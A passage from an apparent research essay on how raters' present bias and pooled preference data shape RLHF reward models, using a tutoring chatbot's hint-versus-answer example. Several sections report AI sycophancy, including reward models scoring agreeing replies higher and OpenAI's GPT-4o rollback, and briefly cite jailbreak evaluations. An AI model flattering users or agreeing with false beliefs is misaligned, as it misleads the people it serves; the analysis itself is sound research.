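Only the difference for reading is statistically significant on its own, but all three go in the same direction. Lu and colleagues attribute the effect to guilt, which students expected to feel less of when the treat was for a friend. The researchers asked about guilt just before each choice, so the question may have pushed people choosing for themselves towards the practical option. But the question can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found a similar effect in another experiment that didn't mention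 guilt. In that experiment, 70 students rated on a nine-point scale how likely they were to buy various products, and the pleasurable ones averaged 4.7 when students were buying for themselves and 5.7 when they were buying for a friend.

Laran (2010), in *Goal Management in Sequential Choices*, reports six experiments in which people chose more indulgently for family and friends than for themselves. People making several choices for themselves usually balance treats with virtuous options, whereas people choosing for others concentrate on pleasure. According to Lu and colleagues, the two groups in one of Laran's laboratory experiments did not differ in their first purchase. They differed only in later purchases, when people choosing for themselves made up for earlier treats. A rater who judges a hundred requests from different strangers has no earlier treats to make up for, so on this account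 she should choose more like the people choosing for others.

A rater is not buying a present, though, and pleasing a friend may be a special case. Two experiments on timing avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In *(Im)patience by Proxy* (de Oliveira, 2020), people scheduled work for themselves and for a friend or stranger. When they knew nothing about the other person's wishes, they chose more impatiently for others, which here means putting work off, much as the full answer does for the algebra student. Shapiro found that people were more patient for others when the choice was about savings. De Oliveira's result seems the better guide, because the work task is closer to homework and a rater usually knows little about the person who sent the request. On balance, judging for someone else is more likely to move a rater towards the full answer than towards the hint.

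### Imaginary cases and no stake

In an imaginary case, someone can look virtuous by saying she would watch the documentary, without having to sit through it. An imaginary deadline also doesn't make anyone tired, so Loewenstein's theory of visceral factors predicts a shift towards should options when choices are hypothetical. But in Lu and colleagues' experiment, 69 percent of those choosing for themselves preferred the comedy, even though nobody received anything.

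Delay may also affect hypothetical choices less than real ones, as it seemed to in Kivetz and Simonson's spa lottery, although the difference there could be due to chance. We can only guess the size of any shift without a direct test that offers the same should and want options to two groups, one choosing for real and the other hypothetically.

Having no stake in a choice is also different from making it in advance. To study this separately, Ifcher and Zarghamee, in *Behavioral Economic Phenomena in Decision-Making for Others*, had people decide for others without gaining or losing anything themselves. A paid rater is in nearly the same position. She earns the same whether or not the student passes the exam, and she never hears the result. A rater who keeps choosing badly for students therefore gets no sign of it, whereas a Quickflix customer who kept ordering documentaries she didn't watch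 could notice the discs piling up.

### What the rater feels while reading

The opposing argument is that the rater still has to read the replies. She feels at once if a reply is easy to follow, flattering or nicely laid out, while its long-term benefits go to someone else weeks later. Her comparison could therefore be an immediate choice in the respect that matters most, and it could favour want options even more than the student's own choice at midnight does.

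To see how strong this argument is, let *S* be the full answer's short-term advantage for the student (6) and *D* the hint's long-term advantage (10). Let *a* be the weight the rater gives to the student's interests compared with her own, and *R* the amount by which she prefers reading the full answer. If she has no present bias on the student's behalf, she picks the hint when

$$a(D - S) > R.$$

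If *R* is zero, the rater picks the hint however little she cares about the student, and the original argument holds. But suppose *R* is 1. A rater who gives the student's interests half the weight of her own compares 0.5 × 4 = 2 with 1 and picks the hint. One who gives them a fifth of the weight compares 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 with 1 and picks the full answer. Both think the hint is better for the student, but the second rater gives the student's interests so little weight that a small difference in reading pleasure decides her choice. Having no stake can therefore make a rater more likely to pick the full answer, whereas delay tends to favor the hint.

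There is evidence that such differences affect ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites studies showing that models built to imitate human judgements favour longer replies, and that people overestimate how factual assertive replies are and prefer replies that agree with them. The format may also contribute, because pairwise comparisons are side-by-side choices, which favoured pleasurable products in O'Donnell's experiments.

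But immediate appeal doesn't always favour the want option. A full solution to an algebra exercise may take several minutes to check, while a rater can read a two-line hint in seconds, so *R* could easily be negative. Flattery probably works better on people who rate replies to their own messages than on people who rate replies to a stranger's. Longer replies are sometimes more useful later, for example when they explain the method. Developers can also tell raters to reward replies that help students learn, and a rater who follows that instruction will pick the hint even if she enjoys reading the full solution more.

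The evidence weakly suggests that quick ratings made without such instructions favour want options. Most experiments on choosing for others support this, as do the known effects of agreement and confidence. The film and food results can't settle the question, because the participants would later receive what they chose.

### When the full answer is a want option

A rater's distance from using the reply matters only if the two replies differ on the should/want dimension, and many pairs don't. If one reply solves a student's equation correctly and the other makes a mistake, the correct one is better both tonight and in the exam, so a rater should pick it at any distance.

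For hints and full answers, there is some evidence of a conflict. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), some students in a course on mathematical proof got access to two AI homework tools earlier than others. One tool gave criticism only after students submitted their own proof. All the students then took an exam without AI. The findings suggest that AI can help students finish their homework without making them better at writing proofs on their own. A participant in another experiment, reported in *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026), described the same trade-off: "I use the AI to finish fast and I know it". To learn anything, this person had to resist using the AI.

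Students can also learn from a full answer. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) argues that asking for the answer first can be a rational way to manage effort when students have a lot of homework. Chloe, a student in the study, wanted the answer with the approach and a detailed explanation. If she reads the explanation, the full answer may be better for her both now and later, in which case it isn't a want option. It is one if she only copies the last line. A rater sees the same text in both cases and can't know which will happen.

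Heavy homework also complicates the comparison between Sunday and midnight. On Sunday the student may not know that she will have two other assignments due on Wednesday. If those assignments raise the value of finishing quickly from 6 to 11, the full answer becomes the better choice even without present bias. She would then be switching because of new information, as in Strack and Taubinsky's snack example.

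### Switching off study mode

Several chatbots let students choose in advance to get hints. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes ChatGPT's study mode, which asks questions and gives hints instead of showing the full answer, and Guided Learning, a similar feature in Google's Gemini. Anthropic's Claude has Learning Mode. In The Decoder's *OpenAI launches study mode for ChatGPT*, an education specialist at Anthropic describes students who worry that shortcuts will stunt their intellectual growth. A student with that worry might well want a chatbot that withholds answers.

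Whether turning on study mode counts as an advance choice depends on when a student does it. OpenAI tells students to select "Study and learn" from a menu and then ask their question. A student who does this is choosing in the moment, because the exercise is already in front of her. If she turns it on during Sunday's planning and leaves it on for the week, she is choosing in advance. In both cases she can go back to the ordinary chatbot at midnight, because study mode is optional (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025).

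A timer comes closer to the advance choices in the food studies. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version for users under 18 with extra controls for parents. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version as including study mode on a timer. A student who sets the timer on Sunday for her weekday evenings is choosing for later. If her parents set it, they are choosing for someone else, and the experiments with friends and strangers are relevant again.

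OpenAI tested study mode by assigning more than 300 college students either to a version of it or to ordinary online resources without AI, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*. Students with study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics, but the results varied by subject. The trial supports calling study mode useful in the longer run, at least for some courses. It doesn't compare hints with full answers, though, and because the researchers assigned the tool, it can't show whether students would choose study mode or keep it on. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a further randomised trial to validate its measures of learning over longer periods.

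To test for dynamic inconsistency, it would help to know how often students who turned study mode on turned it off before finishing their work. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, measured something similar in a large programming course. Their chatbot explained ideas without writing code, but a "See Solution" button removed the restriction. Half of the 885 students pressed it for at least one of three exercises, and 14 percent did so for all three. Those who used it for all three averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Weaker students may have needed more help, so the gap doesn't show that the solutions harmed them.

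Some students blamed the deadline, and one wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy". Yet those who started on the last day were no more likely to press the button than most of those who started earlier:

| Day the student started | Students | Used "See Solution" |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 54 | 35% |
| Second to seventh day listed | 571 | about 50% |
| Deadline day | 258 | 50% |

The low figure for the first day would be unlikely to occur by chance if it were the only comparison. But it is one of eight, and the differences across all eight were not significant. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that using the solutions was independent of procrastination.

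This counts against deadline pressure as the main cause, but not against present bias. In the β–δ model, a student who opens the exercise a week early faces the effort now and the benefits of learning later, just as she would on the last evening. A nearer deadline changes her choice only if it makes a quick answer more valuable. The results are also a poor measure of broken plans, because the researchers turned the restriction on and the students never chose it. Some pressed the button out of curiosity or to check their own work. The chatbot also received the text of the exercise only if students supplied it, which may have made its hints frustrating.

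### What students plan and what they do

Students asked about AI tutors in general say they want hints. Of the 330 in *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3 percent wanted the tutor to give them the correct answer when they were stuck, and 55 percent wrote that it should never do so. But *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 real conversations between students and AI systems, and found that students ignored the guidance 49 percent of the time and directly asked for answers 18 percent of the time. These students also moved from exploring ideas towards extracting answers during assessment periods.

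The 3 and 18 percent figures come from different people and measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that students abandoned their plans. A student can also ask a tutor for an answer while still wanting it to withhold answers. To detect a change of mind, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, describe a Python course with 217 students. In week 2, students wrote down their goals and their own rules for using AI. One planned to word requests so that the AI would help without giving the answer, and others set a minimum time to try alone first. Nobody enforced the rules. Students reviewed them in week 5 and reported in week 11 whether they had kept them.

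Of the 185 people who completed the final report, 58 percent said the exercise had changed how they thought about using AI. But 11 percent valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure. One of them described starting assignments far too late and using AI to submit on time. This closely resembles the case of the student who prefers hints on Sunday and asks for the answer at midnight. Another 13 percent had forgotten the rules between reviews, which is a failure of memory and not evidence of present bias.

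The 11 percent is a rough figure because Padiyath and colleagues read the reports without a formal coding scheme, and students may not have noticed or admitted every lapse. Those who never submitted the final report may have lapsed more often. But students wrote their rules for a course assignment, so some may have promised more restraint than they intended. The researchers also don't count the students who planned to use AI freely and then held back, so the study can't show how one-sided the changes were. Not every plan favoured the should option, since one student openly preferred getting the points without understanding the material to understanding it without getting the points.

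Chen and colleagues made a much larger comparison using an existing dataset, PRISM. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities were to them in an AI system. They then wrote their own messages and rated up to four replies to each opening message, 29,347 replies in all. This made them users as well as raters. Their ratings were at least as closely related to length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey hadn't asked about, as to text-based measures of the qualities it had asked about.

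In the survey, participants rated the importance of factuality at 88.7 out of 100 on average and fluency at 86.8. When they later explained why they had chosen a reply, they rated fluency higher, at 82.6 to factuality's 79.4. If this is a shift, it is in the direction present bias would predict, because fluency is pleasant while reading and accuracy often matters later. But about three in five conversations were about values or controversial topics, where facts may have seemed less decisive. The two sets of ratings also measured different things, since the survey covered importance in general and the later ratings covered importance in choosing one reply over another.

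Most of the mismatch probably has nothing to do with time. Participants who gave a quality higher priority did tend to favour models that *other* participants had judged strong on it, which suggests that the text measures missed part of what people meant. Concrete requests also predicted ratings better than general priorities did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight when they rated later replies. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) finds that people convey their preferences to an AI system better through choices than through written instructions, largely because they struggle to put those preferences into words. A student who writes "help me learn" on Sunday may already mean that the chatbot should give her the answer after three failed attempts.

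The studies by Padiyath and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that what people say they want from AI is an imperfect guide to how they use or rate it. Read and van Leeuwen had the same people choose from the same snacks both in advance and in the moment. Neither AI study did this with a pair of replies, so they don't show how many students who choose the hint on Sunday would choose the full answer on Tuesday night.

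## What a reward model learns from advance, immediate and mixed comparisons

Suppose researchers ran the missing study. On Sunday they ask students whether they want a hint or the full answer for that week's algebra exercises, and at midnight on Tuesday they ask the same students again. They fit one reward model to the Sunday choices and another to the midnight choices. If the students are present-biased, the two models can rank the hint and the full answer in opposite orders, even though each correctly describes what the students chose.

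### Present bias in the Bradley–Terry formula

Let *S* again be the full answer's short-term advantage and *D* the hint's long-term advantage, with δ = 1. On Sunday β scales down both, and at midnight only *D*. If the students' choices are equally noisy on both occasions, the Bradley–Terry log-odds of choosing the hint are

$$\text{advance: } \beta(D - S), \qquad \text{immediate: } \beta D - S.$$

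The size of a unit now matters, because larger differences in value make choices more consistent. Let *S* = 3, *D* = 4 and β = 0.5. The advance log-odds are 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5, so the hint wins 62 percent of the Sunday comparisons. The immediate log-odds are 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1, so it wins 27 percent of the midnight comparisons. The reward model trained on the Sunday comparisons scores the hint 0.5 above the full answer, and the one trained on the midnight comparisons scores it 1 below.

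The two expressions differ by (1 − β)*S*, which is 1.5 here. *D* cancels, so timing affects a comparison only through the difference in immediate appeal. The two reward models therefore differ most on pairs in which one reply has much more immediate appeal than the other.

The example's gap of 1.5 is near the top of the range found for food. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, the share choosing fruit fell from 50 to 17 percent, a drop of about 1.6 in log-odds. In Sadoff and colleagues' grocery study, the weight on fruit and vegetables fell by about 25 percent, but this was a gap of only about 0.05. A smaller gap than the example's reverses the ranking only if the two options were nearly tied to begin with.

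Advance comparisons also tend to be less decisive, because delay shrinks the whole difference between the options. Someone without present bias would choose the hint 73 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for these students on Sunday. This makes the advance ranking harder to learn. It takes about 60 Sunday comparisons, but only about 15 midnight ones, for the expected majority to rule out an even split at the 5 percent level. In simulations, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, likewise found that reward models ranked options less accurately when the options' true scores were close together, especially when data were scarce.

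There are exceptions. If the hint were worth 10 units more later instead of 4, it would win 97 percent of advance comparisons and 88 percent of immediate ones, because the full answer's appeal at midnight would partly offset the hint's large advantage.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal noise. If the noise instead comes from students' mistakes about how much they will benefit, β shrinks those mistakes along with the benefits, and the advance log-odds become *D* − *S* = 1 instead of 0.5. The two rankings are still opposite, but the Sunday choices become as decisive as the midnight ones.

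### Pooling the two kinds of comparison

Now suppose the developers combine both sets of choices without recording when the students made them. With equal numbers of each, the hint wins (62.2 + 26.9)/2 = 44.6 percent of the comparisons. The fitted log-odds are ln(0.446/0.554), or about −0.22, which describes the students neither on Sunday nor at midnight. Other mixtures give other rankings:

| Share of advance comparisons | Hint wins | Fitted log-odds |
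|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | −1.00 |
| 25% | 35.7% | −0.59 |
| 50% | 44.6% | −0.22 |
| 75% | 53.4% | 0.14 |
| 100% | 62.2% | 0.50 |

The reward model scores the full answer higher when advance comparisons make up less than 65 percent of the total, and the hint higher when they make up more. If the Sunday choices were as decisive as the midnight ones, the ranking would flip at 50 percent. The developers could therefore change which reply scores higher just by collecting more comparisons of one kind, even if what the students want on each occasion stayed the same.

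In an equal mixture of advance and immediate comparisons, the two replies tie when the advance and immediate log-odds are equal and opposite, which happens when *S* = 2β*D*/(1 + β). A student with a present-bias factor of 2β/(1 + β) would be indifferent at midnight in exactly the same cases. With β = 0.5 that factor is about 0.67, so the majority choice matches what a somewhat less present-biased student would choose at midnight.

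Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same kind of average for raters whose judgement shifts under stress. They propose ways to test for such a shift but have not measured one. Their reasoning about sample size also applies to present bias. The effects of passing states tend to fade as labels accumulate if the states push raters in both directions around a stable preference, but not if they mostly push one way. Present bias always pushes towards the want option, so more data from the same mixture only estimates that mixture more precisely.

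Developers cannot easily separate the two kinds of choice afterwards either. A win rate of 44.6 percent could also come from a single group of students whose log-odds are −0.22 at all times. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reports more generally that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the hidden types of annotator behind them, and that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three replies.

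Pooling also ignores much of how strongly people feel. If the Sunday choices stay the same but the students at midnight are so tired that they never choose the hint, the flip point rises from 65 to 80 percent. It can't rise any further, however tempting the full answer becomes, because the hint already loses every midnight comparison. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixed population gives too much weight to people who are nearly undecided and too little to people who are sure. In the paper's example, 70 percent of users slightly prefer one option and 30 percent strongly prefer the other. The fitted model favours the first option, no matter how much the minority would lose.

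### Hidden context and the Borda count

The time of choosing is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. Their other examples include the annotator's identity, the date and various kinds of irrationality. They prove that, with unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count. This score from voting theory is an option's average probability of winning against each of the others.

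With two options, the Borda count simply follows the majority. With three, it can overrule the majority. Suppose the chatbot can also refuse to help until the student has done some practice exercises. This reply is unpleasant that night but more useful later than either of the others:

| Reply | Short-term benefit | Long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 3 | 0 |
| Hint | 0 | 4 |
| Practice first | −6 | 10 |

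Hint and full answer still differ by *S* = 3 and *D* = 4. Let 60 percent of the comparisons be advance choices. The next table shows how often the first reply in each pair wins, and what the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict:

| Pair | Advance | Immediate | Pooled | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint or full answer | 62.2% | 26.9% | 48.1% | 50.8% |
| Hint or practice first | 50.0% | 95.3% | 68.1% | 65.4% |
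| Full answer or practice first | 37.8% | 98.2% | 61.9% | 64.6% |

The reward model scores the hint higher than the full answer, even though 52 percent prefer the full answer when the two are compared. At midnight almost nobody wants to practise first, so the hint and the full answer both beat that option easily, by similar margins. On Sunday practising first is much more popular, and the hint does better against it than the full answer does. Averaged over comparisons with the other two replies, the hint wins 58.1 percent of the time and the full answer 56.9 percent.

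The mismatch in the last two columns is a sign that the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, meaning that no set of scores can reproduce the data. The model fits the Sunday and midnight choices exactly when they are taken separately, but not the mixture. Under the model, the log-odds for hint against practice must equal the log-odds for hint against full answer plus those for full answer against practice. In the pooled data, the first is 0.76 and the sum is 0.41. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the model is misspecified, the standard method finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. With only two replies, the model would have fit the mixture perfectly, and the developers would have had no sign of a problem.

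Developers could not conclude even from a poor fit that timing was the cause, since stable disagreement between students produces the same pattern. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single reward model that developers fit to a varied population as the preferences of a "mythical" user. Here the mythical user is a student who chooses at no particular time. Gölz and colleagues also show that how developers sample the pairs can greatly affect how well the trained system serves people on average. The result in the algebra example also depends on which pairs are sampled, because the full answer would rank first if raters never saw the practice reply.

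Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which hidden context is harmless. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Present bias breaks this condition, because choosing in the moment rather than in advance raises an option's value by (1 − β) times its short-term benefit, and options differ in that benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pairwise choices with hidden context, even with unlimited data. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that with more than one annotator, no algorithm can recover average rewards for every possible population.

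Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator does better in some cases. It fits scores that agree with the raters' choices as often as possible, regardless of how far apart the scores are. In the example, it would put the full answer back above the hint. In their simulations with artificial users, it disagreed with the population's average preferences 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the standard method. Whether it would help with timing depends on whether developers want the average of advance and immediate values. Like the standard method, it still mixes the two kinds of choice.

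Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of pooling on real data, using a set of comparisons from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the pairs by how helpful the replies were and the other half by how harmless they were. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

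| Labels used | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled reward model fell between the other two on both measures, much as pooled advance and immediate choices do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. In one version, the replies accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores when the labels were mixed, compared with 89 percent with helpfulness labels alone and 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone. Developers could use such a drop to detect a mixture they hadn't recorded. Ranking replies by the bottom of their range halved the jailbreak figure, to 13 percent, but this is not an obvious remedy for differences in timing, because the hint does badly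 at midnight and the full answer on Sunday.

### Whether raters judge a reply by what comes after it

So far the students' choices have reflected both short-term and long-term benefits. But much of the work on learning from comparisons has assumed that people judge a piece of behaviour only by the rewards that fall within it. Under that assumption, a reward model fitted to the Sunday choices implies that the hint is 0.5 units more rewarding than the full answer during the exchange. The hint is actually 3 units less rewarding during the exchange and 4 units more rewarding later.

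*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares this assumption with an alternative it calls regret. One of its illustrations uses two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The rewards within the first clip are higher because it contains no damage yet, but most people would probably prefer the second because the car ends up safe. Regret therefore counts both the rewards within each clip and how good the situation is at its start and end.

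To test this, they taught people the rules of a game about a delivery van, then asked them to compare clips of the van's route. The final data contained 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these choices better than the model based on rewards within the clip, with an average error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. These errors are logarithmic, so the regret model typically gave the option people picked a probability of about 57 percent, and the reward model about 54 percent. The improvement is modest, but among pairs with the same difference in rewards, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

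The study shows that people consider the future when they judge behaviour, but it doesn't show how heavily they discount it. The participants weren't waiting for anything themselves, and the regret model gives the future full weight. To describe a present-biased person choosing in the moment, the model would have to multiply the value of each clip's end state by β.

The same problem arises with chatbots. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that defining rewards as immediate benefit misses how people look ahead when they judge the steps of a solution. A hint is one such step. Knox and colleagues also point out that in the best-known language-model applications, each item compared is a single step long. If people judged each item only by its immediate reward, the discount factor they applied to later rewards would not affect their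 choices, so no number of comparisons could reveal that factor.

A reward model can still be useful when developers misinterpret its scores. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes they choose by the rewards within each clip. The algorithm then learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and the paper uses this to explain why that assumption often works well in practice. But the result concerns people who agree on the best action, unlike the students on Sunday and at midnight.

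### What training does with the scores

Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward while staying close to the model they started from. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exact solution to this problem. If the starting model gives reply *y* with probability π₀(*y*) and the reward model scores it *r*(*y*), the ideal trained model gives it with probability

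$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{c\, r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{c\, r(y')}},$$

where *c* measures how strongly the developers optimise for reward. The odds of a hint against a full answer are therefore multiplied by *e* to the power of *c* times the gap in their scores. If the starting model gives hints half the time, the trained model gives them this often:

| Strength *c* | Advance labels | Equal mixture | Immediate labels |
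|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 92% | 25% | 1% |
| 20 | over 99% | 1% | under 1% |

When optimisation is weak, the chatbot's replies reproduce the split in the students' choices, but strong optimisation makes it almost always give the higher-scoring reply. Under strong optimisation, a mixture in which students chose the hint 45 percent of the time therefore produces nearly the same chatbot as midnight choices alone.

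Near the flip point, small changes in the data have large effects. At *c* = 20, raising the share of advance comparisons from 60 to 70 percent raises the share of hints from 18 to 79 percent. With advance comparisons still at 60 percent, adding the practice reply to the comparisons raises the share of hints from 18 to 66 percent, because the hint is now slightly ahead on Borda count.

Some developers instead have the model write several replies and keep the one with the highest score. If all hints get one score and all full answers get another, the result depends only on which score is higher. Suppose the starting model gives hints half the time and writes four replies. The reply kept will be a hint 94 percent of the time if hints score higher, and 6 percent of the time if full answers do.

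Real scores vary from one hint to the next, which complicates this. Shapira and colleagues show that a few replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the average under strong optimisation. Training also changes little if the starting model almost never writes one of the two kinds of reply.

Their experiments nevertheless support the basic mechanism. They studied sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with a user's mistaken belief, using questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets increased sycophancy on those questions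 and reduced it on the others. The gap in scores predicted the direction of the change, but the experiments don't show whether present bias among raters caused the gap.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, apparently because the mix of rewards used in training had changed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its small trials before the launch hadn't caught the problem, because the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company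 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Thumbs ratings resemble immediate choices because users give them soon after reading a reply to their own message. OpenAI combined separate reward signals instead of pooling labels, but this makes little difference to the arithmetic. In a weighted average of the two algebra reward models, the ranking flips when the advance model has two thirds of the weight, compared with 65 percent for pooled labels. The case is weaker evidence about present bias, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report each change's effect separately. Users may also have liked agreeable replies just as much a week later.

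## Inferring preferences with an explicit model of present bias

When a student asks for the full answer at midnight, a standard reward model scores the full answer higher. Developers could instead model how a present-biased person chooses, and use her choices to infer both her preferences and her bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) is an early demonstration of this approach in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave. Most such methods assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A method that allows only for random slips may predict the smoking very well and still wrongly infer that this person values smoking.

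### Working backwards from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues simulate people walking across a small grid of streets to a restaurant. The program that plans their routes uses hyperbolic discounting, so a benefit *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value. A larger *k* means steeper discounting. Suppose *k* is 1, a doughnut is worth 5 units, lunch at a vegetarian café is worth 10, and the shortest way to the café passes the doughnut shop.

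| Where the walker is | Doughnut | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 5 steps from the shop and 8 from the café | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| Beside the shop, 1 step from it and 4 from the café | 2.50 | 2.00 |

A naive walker sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut. A sophisticated walker foresees this and looks for a detour that avoids the shop. If the detour makes the café 10 steps away, lunch there is worth 0.91 to her at the start. That is still more than the doughnut's 0.83, so she takes the detour. In the full model, each restaurant gives one benefit on arrival and another a step later, and walkers sometimes take a worse step by chance.

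Evans and colleagues run this program for many hypothetical people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount, how often they make mistakes, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. For each person, the program calculates the probability of the observed route. Following Bayes' rule, the researchers multiply this by the probability they gave that person before seeing the route, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

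Suppose a walker who heads for the café and then turns into the doughnut shop must be either a consistent doughnut-lover or a naive café-lover. A consistent doughnut-lover would take this roundabout route 2 percent of the time, and a naive café-lover 60 percent of the time. If nine people in ten are consistent, multiplying each type's share of the population by its chance of taking the route gives 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The walker is therefore a naive café-lover with probability 0.06/0.078, or 77 percent.

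In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once, by the detour. Their program gives a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour. If the program doesn't allow for time inconsistency, it infers that she prefers doughnuts. The 59 percent depends on the program's starting assumptions, and it rises if they make frequent slips less plausible.

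The researchers compared these inferences with people's. They told 120 people that a walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. These judges rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the two routes. Another 71 people, who were not given this information, wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker had a false belief, such as thinking a closed noodle shop was open, or simply liked one shop better. The program's three leading kinds of explanation for each route matched the judges'.

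When 50 people saw the three lunches, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues give a 95 percent margin of 7 points, but 7 points is the standard error for a group of this size. The 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 68 percent, so opinion may be evenly split. Even so, the judges were clearly not just counting visits. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that an inference is accurate, since no real person walked these routes, and Evans and colleagues themselves call for a better standard.

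### What choices at two delays reveal

For pairwise comparisons, the calculation is simpler. In the algebra example, the log-odds of choosing the hint were β(*D* − *S*) = 0.5 on Sunday and β*D* − *S* = −1 at midnight. These are two equations with three unknowns, so many combinations fit equally well:

| β | Full answer's short-term advantage *S* | Hint's long-term advantage *D* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
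| 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 8.125 |

The hint is ahead overall in every row, because the Sunday log-odds have the same sign as *D* − *S*. But the rows differ in the strength of the bias and the size of the benefits. Comparing more replies of this kind doesn't help, because each new reply adds two equations and two unknowns.

A pair that differs only in immediate payoff would supply the missing equation. For example, students could choose between getting a hint immediately and getting the same hint after an irritating thirty-second wait. If avoiding the wait is worth *M*, the log-odds of choosing the immediate hint are β*M* in advance and *M* in the moment, and their ratio is β. If students chose the immediate hint 73 percent of the time on Sunday and 88 percent at midnight, the log-odds would be 1 and 2, so *M* = 2 and β = 0.5. The earlier equations then give *S* = 3 and *D* = 4.

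Estimating β precisely takes a lot of data. With 200 independent choices between the options in this calibration pair at each delay, the 95 percent interval for β would run from about 0.3 to 0.7. *S* could then be anywhere from about 2.2 to 4.8, even if developers knew the log-odds for the hint and the full answer exactly. With 1,000 choices at each delay, the interval for β would narrow to about 0.42 to 0.58.

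The method works only because the students are inconsistent. If β were 1, both log-odds would equal *D* − *S*, and no number of repetitions could separate the two benefits. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes another bias that makes preferences easier to infer. A rational person avoids a hole regardless of the value of the rewards near it, so her path reveals nothing about their value. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so her path shows which one is larger.

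### Whether the noise is the same at both delays

The ratio equals β only if choices are equally noisy on both occasions. Suppose students have no present bias but think less carefully about next week, which halves their log-odds on Sunday. The ratio would again be 0.5, and developers would mistake carelessness for present bias. However, a change in noise alone can't reverse a majority, so it wouldn't explain the switch from the hint to the full answer.

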